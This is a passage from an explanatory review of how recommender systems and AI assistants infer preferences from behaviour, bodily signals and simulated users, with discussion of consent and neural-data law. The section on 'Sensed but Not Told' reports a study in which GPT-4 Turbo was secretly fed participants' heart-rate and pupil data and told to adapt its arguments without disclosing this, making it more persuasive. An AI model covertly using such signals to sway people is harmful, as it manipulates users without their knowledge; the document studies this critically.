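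This complicates the case for continuous consent, since the heaviest use comes just before the person leaves. But the model also partly supports that case. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so each visit is better evidence of agreement than anything the person clicks once inside. Still, a visit shows only that they expect the feed as a whole to be worth it. Someone who opens it for news of their cousins may put up with everything else in it. The model also assumes that people judge the value of a visit correctly, and those who underestimate how strongly the app will tempt them will keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

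Engagement can also mislead when no impulsive self is involved. A long series of tutorials keeps people watching when one short video would have told them what they needed. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no item is very moreish and all items have similar value, but it is hard to know whether a particular feed meets those conditions.

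A company can learn what session lengths don't show by asking users a few questions. If users of the hooking feed say they meant to look at two items and the records show six, the four extra items imply that p is 80%. The company can also ask how satisfied people were after sessions of different lengths, because long sessions eventually go with greater benefit when q is higher than p, and with less when p is higher. It could survey a small sample and then use its behavioural data where that data agrees with the survey.

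The model is theoretical and simplified. It assumes that items come at random from an unchanging mix and that nothing the person sees changes what they want later, so it leaves out the kind of influence that converted Bob. It also assumes that what a person wants on reflection should take priority over what they want in the moment. That seems right for someone who regrets a lost evening, but the Twitter audit is a reason for caution, because people cut out their political opponents when they gave considered answers.

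### Whether the buttons work

Feeds offer ways to object to recommendations. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit, tested YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers, whose browsers recorded more than 560 million recommended videos. *Does This Button Work?* is old by the standards of recommendation systems, but it directly tested whether users could change what was recommended to them.

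The volunteers installed an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. According to a press account, *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, the extension then sent YouTube different signals for different participants, and for a control group it sent nothing. This let the researchers compare unwanted recommendations after each signal with those that would have come anyway. Mozilla gives these results:

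| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

For every 100 unwanted videos that people would otherwise have seen, they still saw 57 after using the strongest control and 89 after pressing "not interested". Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people, and DataEthics reports that 39.3% of them thought the controls made no difference. The controls did have some effect, but the 11% reduction from pressing "not interested" would be hard to notice.

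YouTube objected that the study did not take account of how its controls work. The objection is partly fair, because a single press is ambiguous. One participant used the extension on a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week and damaged her bones. They may have wanted to avoid that video, that channel or every video about strange diets. If YouTube interprets the press narrowly and Mozilla interprets it broadly, YouTube will conclude that the button worked when Mozilla concludes that it failed. Still, people can't give a clearer instruction if YouTube doesn't tell them what the button will do.

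X's code suggests why such buttons can be weak. The system removes posts that match a muted word or blocked account before it scores anything. "Not interested" instead enters the scoring formula as the predicted chance that the reader will press it on the next post. If the reader with the sore knee presses it on one political argument, the model might raise that prediction for the next argument from 0.4% to 0.6%. The next argument then scores 0.43 instead of 0.53, which still places it above the exercises, so she sees no change. This is another effect of averaging. A heavier weight would help, and X has apparently been increasing it, but only a test like Mozilla's could show how much difference a press makes.

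Facebook now lets people object in words. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announced in October that users can list the topics they want, and that after they press "not interested" the site may ask what they disliked. Their answers could make the button press much less ambiguous. Meta says recommendations respond within the same session, but gives no measurements. It also says it combines what people write with everything it already understands about what they enjoy. Someone who asks for less politics may therefore still see political posts because they clicked on them for years. An independent test could take people who make such a request and people who don't, and compare their feeds a month later.

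### The case for behaviour

Companies still have good reasons to learn from behaviour, because behavioural data takes people no effort to provide and is available in enormous quantities. Kleinberg and colleagues say survey data is orders of magnitude scarcer, and Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe what people say they want, even counting feedback buttons. A company that used only deliberate feedback would know almost nothing about most of its users.

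What people say they want can also be unreliable. Someone might ask for long foreign documentaries because they like to think of themselves as a person who watches them, then abandon every one after two minutes. Filling their feed with documentaries would follow their instructions but serve them badly. Rating twenty tweets in a row is also tiring, and Milli and colleagues could not rule out that fatigue affected some answers.

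The main advantage of behavioural data is that it can reveal a change before the person thinks to report it. If an assistant has stored the fact that someone is vegetarian and they begin to open fish recipes, the clicks are more current than the written entry. But they don't show whether the person has changed their diet or is cooking for a guest. The assistant could treat the clicks as a reason to ask, not as a decision, and leave the entry alone until the person answers.

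### Follow-ups, retries and accepted suggestions

Conversations with chat assistants also contain behavioural signals, some much clearer than a click. A user who replies, "No, I meant the train from Leeds," has stated the correction in words. The assistant can use the whole exchange when it writes the next answer, so the correction can take effect at once.

Other signals are harder to interpret. A user who asks for an example may have found the answer confusing or interesting. Someone who requests a second version of a wedding toast may have disliked the first or may want a choice. A user may accept a suggestion because they agree with it or because accepting it is quicker than changing it, as with Long and Chilton's traveller, who kept paying with a personal card.

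Some invented figures illustrate how much the difference matters. Suppose people request a new answer after 30% of the answers they dislike and 20% of those they like. If an assistant starts with a 50% probability that the user disliked an answer, a request for a new one raises it to only 60%. If people write "that's wrong" after 20% of the answers they dislike and 1% of those they like, that message raises the probability from 50% to about 95%. A system that counted both simply as negative feedback would lose most of the information in the second.

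With millions of conversations, a company can average out much of this noise and learn, for example, that a new model causes more retries than the old one. But more data won't remove a bias. If flattered users are less likely to ask for another answer, it will only make the company more confident that flattery works. Long conversations are just as misleading, for the same reason as the overlong tutorials. An assistant that needs six messages to book a table keeps its user engaged for longer than one that needs two. In PRISM-X, measures such as how many messages people sent identified their favourite model only a little more often than chance.

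Averaging helps much less with one person, who may retry only a few answers in a month and for different reasons each time. A personalised assistant that learned from those retries would have very little evidence for its guess about what the user wants, and the user could not read or correct that guess unless the assistant wrote it down.

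## Eye movements and bodily signals: the IFLLM study and neural data laws

People who never rate an assistant's answer or ask for another still scroll, pause and look back at earlier sentences as they read. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) tests whether these movements show which answer a person prefers. It cites research in which only 1–3% of users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so a company that could learn from reading behaviour would have far more data.

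### Recording how people read

IFLLM is a dataset of 1,336 questions that 59 paid workers asked language models. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each picked topics they wanted to know more about, then calibrated a program that used a webcam to estimate where on the screen they were looking. They asked at least three questions on each topic. In about half the tasks, they saw answers from two models side by side and said which they preferred. In the rest, they saw one answer at a time and scored it. With the workers' consent, the website logged the position of their gaze and mouse about ten times a second, but it did not keep the webcam video.

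The researchers then turned each log into features, numbers that summarise how someone read. These included how far the person got through each answer, how long they spent on it, and where in the text they were during each twentieth of the session. For paired answers, the features also included comparisons between the left and right sides.

The reward model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the features, such as whether the reader got further through the left answer than the right. The forest learned from the workers' stated choices. People tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to finish them, so if someone read all of one answer and only a third of the other, the forest would usually predict that they preferred the first.

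### What the mouse and the eyes added

A reward model that saw only the text predicted the workers' choices 55% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 53% of the time on the same pairs. The pairs were hard because all the answers came from good models and the workers didn't know the topics well. Adding reading behaviour raised the reward model's accuracy to 64%.

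The 64% figure is probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all their data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. With all features included, the forest was right 61% of the time. Even at 64%, one reading is weak evidence. In the noisy-choice formula it would have a β of about 0.6, so it would take four agreeing readings to outweigh one explicit request with a β of 2.

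The researchers then fine-tuned eight small models, each with one to four billion weights, on the predicted preferences. GPT-4.1-mini scored each model's answers to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after the fine-tuning.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy at predicting choices | Average gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
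| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated choices | – | 0.11 |

Adding gaze to the mouse data slightly improved the forest's predictions but nearly halved the models' gain from training, perhaps because the forest had learned from noise in the webcam data. Training therefore worked better without the webcam, the more intrusive of the two sensors. The mouse data was informative mainly for long answers, which people had to scroll through.

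The forest learned what the mouse movements meant from the same stated choices, so the last row doesn't by itself show that the movements are a better guide to what a person wants. The forest also produced a confidence estimate for each prediction, which let the training concentrate on the clearest cases. The stated choices had no such estimates, and the researchers trained on them with a different version of the method.

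The sample limits how far the results generalise. 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, and all of them were experienced annotators whose job was to read and compare. Someone glancing at a recipe on a phone behaves differently, and most users see only one answer at a time. The forest's predictions of a single answer's score explained about 5% of the variation, though workers' scores rarely varied much within a session.

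Human raters also evaluated one of the eight models on 30 questions. They judged the version trained on gaze and mouse data better than the original in 37% of cases and worse in 15%, while the version trained on text alone did slightly worse than the original. The raters agreed only weakly, and they did not evaluate the mouse-only version. The study is good evidence that reading behaviour contains some information about preferences, but it does not reliably show how much a commercial assistant would gain from using it.

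A company that relied on this method would also have to keep recording its users, because the forest can't evaluate a new model's answers until people have read them. Chang and colleagues warn that their work might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

### Heart rate, skin conductance and perceived errors

People can hold a mouse still, but they have much less control over their heart rate, pupil size or sweating, which changes how well the skin conducts electricity. These signals show how strongly the body is reacting (arousal), but not whether the person likes what they are reacting to.

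In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave such signals to a chatbot. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size, and each had four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held. In two of the four, the model received figures for how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with instructions to infer the participant's state and adapt to it without mentioning the signals. Participants did not learn until after the second conversation that the chatbot could read these signals.

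While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it used the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole session, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. After the disclosure, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33, small enough to be due to chance, but the researchers found no clear change in how far opinions moved. The disclosure always came halfway through, so fatigue or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings.

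It is also unclear whether the heart-rate data caused the persuasion. When the researchers switched sensing off, they removed both the data and the instructions to adapt. The chatbot was also more assertive with sensing on, using question marks in 68% of replies compared with 92% when sensing was off, and that style may persuade people by itself. A fairer test would keep the instructions and give the model another person's heart rate.

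Other researchers have used bodily signals to choose when to offer help, rather than when to present arguments. Wei and colleagues cite a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues that used skin conductance and mouse behaviour to determine when a language model should help people with a survey.

One brain signal, the error-related potential, comes closer to a judgement. It is a brief electrical response that occurs when someone notices a mistake, and electrodes on the scalp can detect it by electroencephalography (EEG). According to *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), the response is automatic and involuntary, so a robot can learn from it without interrupting the person watching. However, many earlier systems had to be recalibrated for each user, which made them hard to use widely.

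For *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), researchers used the signal to help train a robot arm to reach a target among obstacles. An arm that earns a reward only when it succeeds learns slowly, because most early attempts earn nothing. The researchers therefore added feedback from the watcher's brain. A simple version of the calculation is:

reward = task reward − w × probability that the watcher perceived an error

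The weight w sets how much the brain signal counts. Suppose the arm gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target, and the decoder wrongly gives a 30% chance of error on every correct move. If w is 0.1, false alarms subtract 1.2 from a successful route of 40 moves, which is more than the reward. If w is 0.02, they subtract 0.24. In the experiment, the arm learned faster with the brain signal, and with some weights its success rate was at times higher than that of an arm trained on the task reward alone.

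These are all laboratory results. Products on sale mostly use bodily signals to monitor or control something, not to teach a model what their wearers want. Smedley (2025) describes headbands and headphones that collect neural data to track stress or sleep. According to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026), algorithms can use such devices to predict when people will be productive and when they should take a break. Mouse tracking is much closer to being widely used as feedback, because any website can do it without extra equipment.

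### What a person agrees to by wearing a sensor

Participants in Wei and colleagues' experiment decided once to put on a headset, which then measured their pupils 120 times a second. Pupil widening is involuntary, unlike tapping thumbs-down. *Cognitive frontiers* makes the same point about brain data, which can reveal thoughts and emotions "often beyond a person's conscious control". This may be part of why PRISM-X's participants found physical reactions recorded by a camera the least acceptable basis for personalisation.

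Involuntary signals avoid some faults of ratings, such as politeness. But the noisy-choice formula treats every signal as a choice between options, and a heartbeat isn't one. If someone's heart speeds up as often at answers they hate as at answers they love, the β for heart rate is zero, however precise the sensor. A system that assumed a fast heart meant approval could learn to give answers that make people angry. It would follow people's impulses even more closely than a feed that learns from clicks.

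Error-related potentials at least distinguish bad from good, but they depend on what the watcher expected. If the robot arm takes a sensible detour around an obstacle that the watcher hasn't noticed, their brain may register an error. When they see the obstacle a moment later and change their mind, the system has already lowered the reward. The watcher needs a way to overrule their first reaction.

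Disclosure doesn't solve this by itself. One of Wei and colleagues' participants knew that the chatbot was using their signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it", so they had no specific inference to correct. Wei and colleagues propose an indicator that always shows whether the model has access to bodily data, and a log of what it received and which instructions it followed. They also propose a mode with no sensing, which would remove both the data and the instructions. This mode matters most for consent, because people could refuse sensing and still use the rest of the service.

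### When the body offers the best controls

A ban on reading bodily signals could remove the only control available to people who can't speak or type. UNESCO notes that brain–computer interfaces can translate brain activity into digital commands, bypass damaged nerves, and let paralysed patients control devices or their own muscles.

Some of these interfaces rely on deliberate mental actions, such as imagining a hand movement to move a cursor. This is explicit feedback because the person means to give it, even though the signal comes from the brain. For consent, whether the person intends the signal matters much more than which part of the body it comes from.

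Involuntary signals could also help. If an interface selects "tea" when its user wanted water, it could detect an error-related potential and cancel the choice much faster than the user could spell out a correction. The interface should still let the user confirm the cancellation, because the decoder will sometimes be wrong.

Withdrawal is harder for these users than for someone who can take off a headband. They may have to ask through the device itself, and removing an implant requires surgery. *Consent in flux* considers trial participants who agree at the start to have their implant removed later. By then, the device may have become part of their daily lives, and they may no longer want it removed. China's 2024 guidelines for this research give participants the right to withdraw at any time, but do not specify how withdrawal should work for an implant.

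This is one of the better cases for continuous consent. Someone who speaks through an implant every day, and says they want to keep it, has given a more informed opinion than they could have before the operation. Holding them to the original agreement could do serious harm. But their daily use shows only that they want the device, not that its manufacturer has permission to train other products on the recordings.

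### What the laws cover

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but it has to judge them case by case, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. By February 2026, four states had laws that treat neural data as a separate category: Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut (Cooley, 2026).

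Colorado and Montana require express consent before a business collects or uses neural data. Truthout reports that businesses must also get separate consent, or offer an opt-out, before disclosing the data to anyone else, and must give people a way to delete it. *State of Mind* (Risk Management Magazine, 2026) reports that a business in Connecticut generally needs express consent unless the processing is reasonably necessary. Connecticut's general privacy act, which now covers neural data, also requires businesses to make revoking consent at least as easy as giving it.

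California puts more of the work on the individual. It classes neural data as sensitive and lets people ask a business to limit certain uses and disclosures, so someone who does nothing has in effect allowed them. From January 2027, people will also be able to have a business delete information it obtained from others, according to Mondaq's *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup* (2026).

These laws are narrower than they sound. According to Spivack and Victory's *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (2025), Connecticut's definition covers only measurements of the central nervous system. Colorado's covers only data used for identification, according to Arnold & Porter (2025). Montana's includes the peripheral nerves but excludes information derived from the downstream physical effects of neural activity. A company that inferred people's preferences from their gaze, pupils or mouse movements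 would therefore probably not need consent under any of these three definitions, though general privacy law might still apply.

A California law signed in September 2026 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions or collect their neural data, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027. Its exceptions, for safety and certain federal requirements, don't depend on the employee's agreement. Not relying on agreement is sensible, because an employee who fears for their job can't easily refuse.

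The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. It prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, even with their consent, except for medical or safety reasons. In most other settings, an organisation that uses emotion recognition has to tell the people exposed to it and follow data protection law, which governs consent and its withdrawal. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A system like Chang and colleagues' might fall outside this definition, because it is unclear whether preferring one answer to another counts as an emotion.

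UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which member states adopted in November 2025, covers far more signals. It applies to eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as well as brain recordings, because all can be used to infer mental states. It recommends that governments require an explicit opt-in, or another legal basis, before anyone collects or shares such data, except in life-threatening emergencies. It also recommends that devices such as smart glasses and earbuds with neural sensors have simple opt-outs, and that workers be able to opt out at any time. According to Inside Privacy, the Recommendation calls for a ban on using neural data to manipulate people through recommender systems.

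But the Recommendation is not binding, so these protections depend on each country writing them into its own law. An opt-out would also apply mainly to future readings. To find out what a system had already inferred from their bodily signals, a person would need something like the log that Wei and colleagues propose.

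## Simulated users and digital twins in place of the person

Heart-rate feedback requires someone to wear a sensor, but simulated feedback doesn't require the person to take part. A model produces the judgement instead, and the person it stands in for may not know that anyone wanted their opinion.

### Why developers simulate people

Collecting judgements from real people is slow and expensive. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues paid participants about £5,500 in total to compare four models. A developer who tests a new version every day can't do that each time, and most users never rate an answer for free. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) add in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that simulated people don't tire, can answer surveys repeatedly, and can face harmful scenarios without anyone getting hurt.

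Developers replace people with models in three main ways. In one, the developer writes principles, such as "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty", and a model picks whichever of two answers fits them better. The model doesn't imitate any particular person, so its choices reflect the principles and its own tendencies.

Another way to simulate a user is to prompt a model with a persona. The prompt might describe a real or invented person, such as a 45-year-old nurse who dislikes long answers, and the model predicts which reply she would choose.

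A digital twin uses far more material from one real person, such as a long interview or hundreds of survey answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) includes this substantial record in its definition of a twin. Even so, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no set of inputs fully captures a person.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Researchers often test personalisation methods on simulated users instead of real ones. To find out how far such tests can be trusted, Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Each prompt contained the person's demographic details, their 2023 statement about how an AI should behave and their description of their values.

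In the easier version, GPT-4o read a participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the harder version, it received the same instructions as the participant, such as to discuss something controversial, then held its own conversations with the four models and ranked them.

As a group, the simulated participants ranked the models much as people had. Kirk and colleagues estimated each model's overall popularity from the human rankings and again from the simulated ones, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 in the easier version and 0.98 in the harder one, where 1 is a perfect match. But with four models, each correlation is based on only four pairs of numbers. The easier version also put pooled fine-tuning ahead of personalised fine-tuning, whereas people had narrowly favoured personalised, so it would have given a developer the wrong answer about whether individual data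 was worth collecting.

To compare rankings one person at a time, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which counts pairs. Four models form six pairs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree:

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / 6

Suppose a participant ranks the models A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the simulation ranks them B, A, C, D. The rankings disagree on only one of the six pairs, A and B, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67, even though the simulation has the wrong favourite. If the simulation ranked them A, D, C, B, it would have the right favourite but reverse three of the six pairs, and tau would be 0. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and 0 on average for random ones.

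The table gives both measures because a ranking can score well on one and badly on the other. The number of matching pairs can be calculated from tau.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order, out of six | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 3.0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 3.3 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 3.7 | 40.1% |
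| The participant's own ratings of the same conversations | 0.57 | 4.7 | 68.8% |

Always guessing personalised fine-tuning, regardless of the individual, would have predicted participants' first choices about as accurately as GPT-4o did in the harder version. Participants were 1.7 times as likely to rank personalised fine-tuning first as they were to rank the generic model first. The ratio was 1.6 for pooled fine-tuning and 0.8 for prompting. Together, these ratios imply that personalised fine-tuning came first about a third of the time.

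A simulation can match a group's averages and still predict individuals poorly. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer short answers and 40 prefer long ones. A simulation that assigned these preferences at random, in the same proportions, would match the totals exactly. But on average it would be right about only 52 people, made up of 36 who prefer short answers and 16 who prefer long ones. The mistakes cancel out in the totals, but about 48 people would still get answers of the wrong length. A company choosing one default for everyone might accept this, but it defeats the purpose of a system meant to follow one person's wishes.

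### How simulated users behave

The simulated participants also favoured familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people raised some of the more sensitive subjects, such as abortion and immigration to the UK. Real people wrote in fragments and made mistakes, while GPT-4o wrote polished paragraphs and often repeated details from its profile. On the 10-point sycophancy scale, simulated users averaged 3.41 and real users 1.18.

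The order in which GPT-4o saw the models strongly affected its choices. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. People stayed close to 25% for every position. Shuffling stops this bias from favouring any one model overall, but a particular person's simulated favourite may still depend more on the model's position than on the person's profile.

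PRISM-X found that real users and models reinforce each other's flattery, which is one of the main risks it identified. Simulated users would also have hidden this risk, because when they became more flattering, the models' next replies became slightly less flattering.

Kirk and colleagues call their approach widely used but relatively naive. The profiles were two years old, GPT-4o was no longer a leading model, and newer methods train the simulator on how people behave. The results are good reason to distrust simple personas, but they don't show how well a twin with much richer data would do.

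### Twins built from interviews and surveys

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, an early large test of richer data, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. To create the twins, they put each person's entire transcript, about 6,500 words, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

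The twins then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They chose the same option as the person 68.85% of the time, compared with 27% for random answers. Two weeks later, the participants themselves repeated their original answers 81.25% of the time. The widely quoted figure of 85% is 68.85 divided by 81.25. It means that the twins came fairly close to the participants' own consistency, though they got nearly a third of the answers wrong.

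Dividing by self-consistency is fair when the aim is to measure a stable attitude, since no model can predict random wavering. It is less suitable for consent. If someone agrees to share their records in June and refuses two weeks later, the refusal replaces the agreement, but the calculation counts the change as inconsistency and penalises the twin less for its errors.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) used surveys instead of interviews. Over four sessions, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other subjects. Their digital twins scored 71.72% on 17 tasks, about 88% of the participants' consistency with their own earlier answers. The measure gives partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 83%. Random answers also earn substantial partial credit, so the raw figure looks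 more impressive than it is.

Several of the researchers who built this dataset then joined Peng and colleagues in a harder test. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. This time the researchers also compared them with models that had less information about each person:

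| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model with 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Twin with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy was no lower than in the first test, but the new comparisons made it much less impressive. Hundreds of personal answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over basic demographic details, a difference that could be due to chance.

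The extra answers did help the twins tell people apart. Peng and colleagues give the example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Models with only demographic details might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point out, so accuracy is the same, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order, which raises their correlation with the real answers. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, and no version of the twins did better than about 0.23, even with newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

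Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, mainly because they calculated them differently. They took one person at a time and compared the twin's answers with that person's across many questions. A twin can score well on this by giving average answers, because most people agree that some things are better than others. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and checked whether the people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. Predicting whether a particular person would agree to something requires capturing these differences between people.

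The earlier twins may also have done well because the questions were familiar. Peng and colleagues warn that the base models could have seen well-known surveys and experiments during training. Their own twins strongly reproduced one classic experimental effect but did not show it in a new version of the task.

A 2026 revision of Park and colleagues' paper is more encouraging. The twins now run on Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and can draw on both the interview and the person's survey answers, except the ones they have to predict. In a comparison covering 200 people, these twins matched the person's answer 73% of the time and a generic simulation's answer 64% of the time. With demographic details alone, the figures were 61% and 75%, so the richer data made the twins less generic and more like the individual. Several of the researchers have a financial interest in Simile, which develops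 such simulations, although they collected the data before the company was founded.

The same twins did poorly at predicting what people did with real money. In five economic games, none of the prompted twins predicted people's choices better than a rule that assigned everyone the average choice. Survey answers are also easier to predict when the interview contains them. Park and colleagues found that the transcripts contained the explicit answer to about one in ten scored questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Using an interview this way is sensible, but a request for permission often concerns something the person has never discussed.

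### What a simulated yes can authorise

Predicting people's permission decisions could spare them many questions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what influences people's decisions to let an agent use their data, then trained a model to predict those decisions. The model was 85.1% accurate overall and 94.4% accurate on its high-confidence predictions. Without any record of a person's earlier choices, accuracy was 66.9%, but one to four examples improved it substantially. So few examples helped because people tended to be consistent in similar situations and often agreed with one another.

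The sessions that Li, Khabra and colleagues examined in their study of agent permissions contained about 29 tool uses each. An agent that had to predict permission for every one would make one or two mistakes per session even at 94.4% accuracy, and about four at 85.1%. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between wrongly sharing data and wrongly withholding it.

A more basic objection is that a prediction of agreement is not agreement. IEEE Computer Society's *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (2018) describes consent as an act that changes the relationship between two people, so that driving someone's car is borrowing with consent and theft without it. A neighbour who correctly predicts that the owner would lend him her car still doesn't have her permission if he takes it without asking. Knowing her better would make his prediction more reliable, but she still wouldn't have agreed.

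A person could let software answer small requests for them, just as a manager can tell an assistant to accept routine invitations without asking about each one. The software's authority would come from that instruction, and predicting the person's answers would only help the software follow it. The person has to know that the software answers for them, which requests it covers and how to stop it. Even an accurate prediction doesn't authorise the software to answer a kind of request that the person never handed over.

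An assistant may need to treat predicted refusals and predicted agreements differently. If it wrongly blocks a request, the user loses some time but can usually allow the request later, whereas the user can't undo the wrongful disclosure of a medical record. The assistant could therefore act on a confident prediction that the user would refuse, agree on the user's behalf only within limits the user has set, and ask about everything else.

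The mistakes may also favour whoever is asking. In Peng and colleagues' studies, twins rated online targeting as less intrusive than the people themselves did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. The twins were also less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education. A company that asked its customers' twins for permission to use the customers' data for advertising might get permission that the customers would have refused. Asking more twins wouldn't help, because they would tend to err in the same direction.

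Automated consent makes more sense where asking people directly is impractical. The IEEE Computer Society summary gives the example of smart environments, where people may have no direct relationship with the systems collecting their information. A visitor to a house full of connected devices can't read a privacy notice for each one, so a phone that automatically sent the visitor's standing refusal would be an improvement. According to the summarised work, automation may improve on take-it-or-leave-it notices, but a continuing partnership in which people keep consenting for themselves is preferable.

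*Can AI be Consentful?* proposes personal AI assistants that monitor how other systems use someone's data and alert them to new uses. These "algorithmic guardians" would handle the tedious monitoring and leave the decision about consent to the person. They would have to be selective, though, or people would dismiss the alerts as they do other notices.

### Consent to being simulated

Building a digital twin of a person needs its own permission, before anyone relies on the twin's answers. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that consenting to data processing is not the same as consenting to be modelled or simulated. An employee who lets her company store her emails for record-keeping has not obviously agreed to let it use them to test how she would react to a pay cut.

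The people interviewed for Park and colleagues' twins gave a narrower consent, under which Stanford University holds the data and may use it only for academic research. The researchers have not released the interviews or the twins built from them, and say that neither will be used commercially. This restriction matters more because some of the researchers later founded a company in the same field.

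Making a dataset public creates a different problem, because removing a participant's answers from the original leaves downloaded copies untouched. The Twin-2K-500 dataset, which identifies people by codes instead of names, has had about 15,000 downloads. Public access lets other researchers check the results. Outsiders can't run new studies on the participants themselves, because the researchers withhold the details needed to reach them, but anyone with a copy can build a twin of a participant and ask it new questions. If that participant later withdrew, nobody could list the twins that already existed.

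Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "shadow twin" for a model of someone's thinking built without their knowledge or meaningful consent, for example from purchased data, workplace monitoring or activity on a platform. An employer might use one to estimate whether a worker will resign or join a union. The worker can't correct the model or object to it, because they don't know it exists. Continuous consent can't justify such a model, since the worker may never have used the system.

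A more accurate shadow twin could be worse for the person, because it gives a manipulator a more reliable way to test what frightens or persuades them. Better prediction therefore makes the person's permission more important. It also makes institutions more tempted to skip asking, because they may find a simulated employee or citizen quicker to consult than a real one and less likely to resist.

### Separate permissions to model, simulate and act

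Bonagiri and colleagues propose dividing consent for high-risk twins into seven permissions, so that agreeing to one doesn't imply agreeing to the rest. Their hypothetical case is Maya, a designer who creates a twin from her emails, documents and meetings. The twin drafts her replies and eventually attends minor meetings in her place. In the table, the examples for data collection and proxy action come from the paper, and the other examples extend her case.

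| Permission | Maya might allow | Maya might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Work documents | Private messages |
| Modelling | Her writing style | Inferences about her mood |
| Simulation | Testing how she would respond to a design | Testing how she would respond to a pay cut |
| Intervention | A reminder that her week is full | Prompts timed to make her accept more work |
| Proxy action | Drafting messages and attending meetings | Sending messages and committing to deadlines |
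| Sharing with others | Giving her team access | Giving recruiters access |
| Secondary use | Improving her own twin | Training a tool that screens job applicants |

The proposal builds on the dynamic consent that Kaye and colleagues developed for biobanks, and adds protections for what the twin does. A label on each message would show whether Maya wrote it, her twin wrote it, or she approved the twin's draft. Logs would record the permissions and model version behind each action. Maya could dispute an inference by saying that it doesn't represent her, without having to prove a technical fault. She could also narrow the twin's powers, pause it or retire it.

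Labels and logs matter because Maya's colleagues may mistake the twin's words for her own. In the example, the twin commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have made plainly. Others then judge her partly by these replies, which may also be used to train the next version of the twin. After reading a hundred mild emails sent in her name, Maya may find it harder to say what tone she would have chosen.

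Seven permissions are a lot to manage, and the proposal is conceptual, with no test of whether people could use them well. Limiting the full set to high-risk uses helps, and defaults could help more. For example, a system could keep everything beyond drafting switched off until the user asks for it, which would protect people who never open the settings.

More detailed options can't make a pressured choice voluntary. If Maya's colleagues all have twins that answer within seconds, she may feel unable to refuse one, however many options the form gives her. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore want people to be able to decline a twin without losing access to work, education, care or public services. They also want independent review when institutions simulate people for high-stakes purposes, so that an employer can't rely on a signed form alone.

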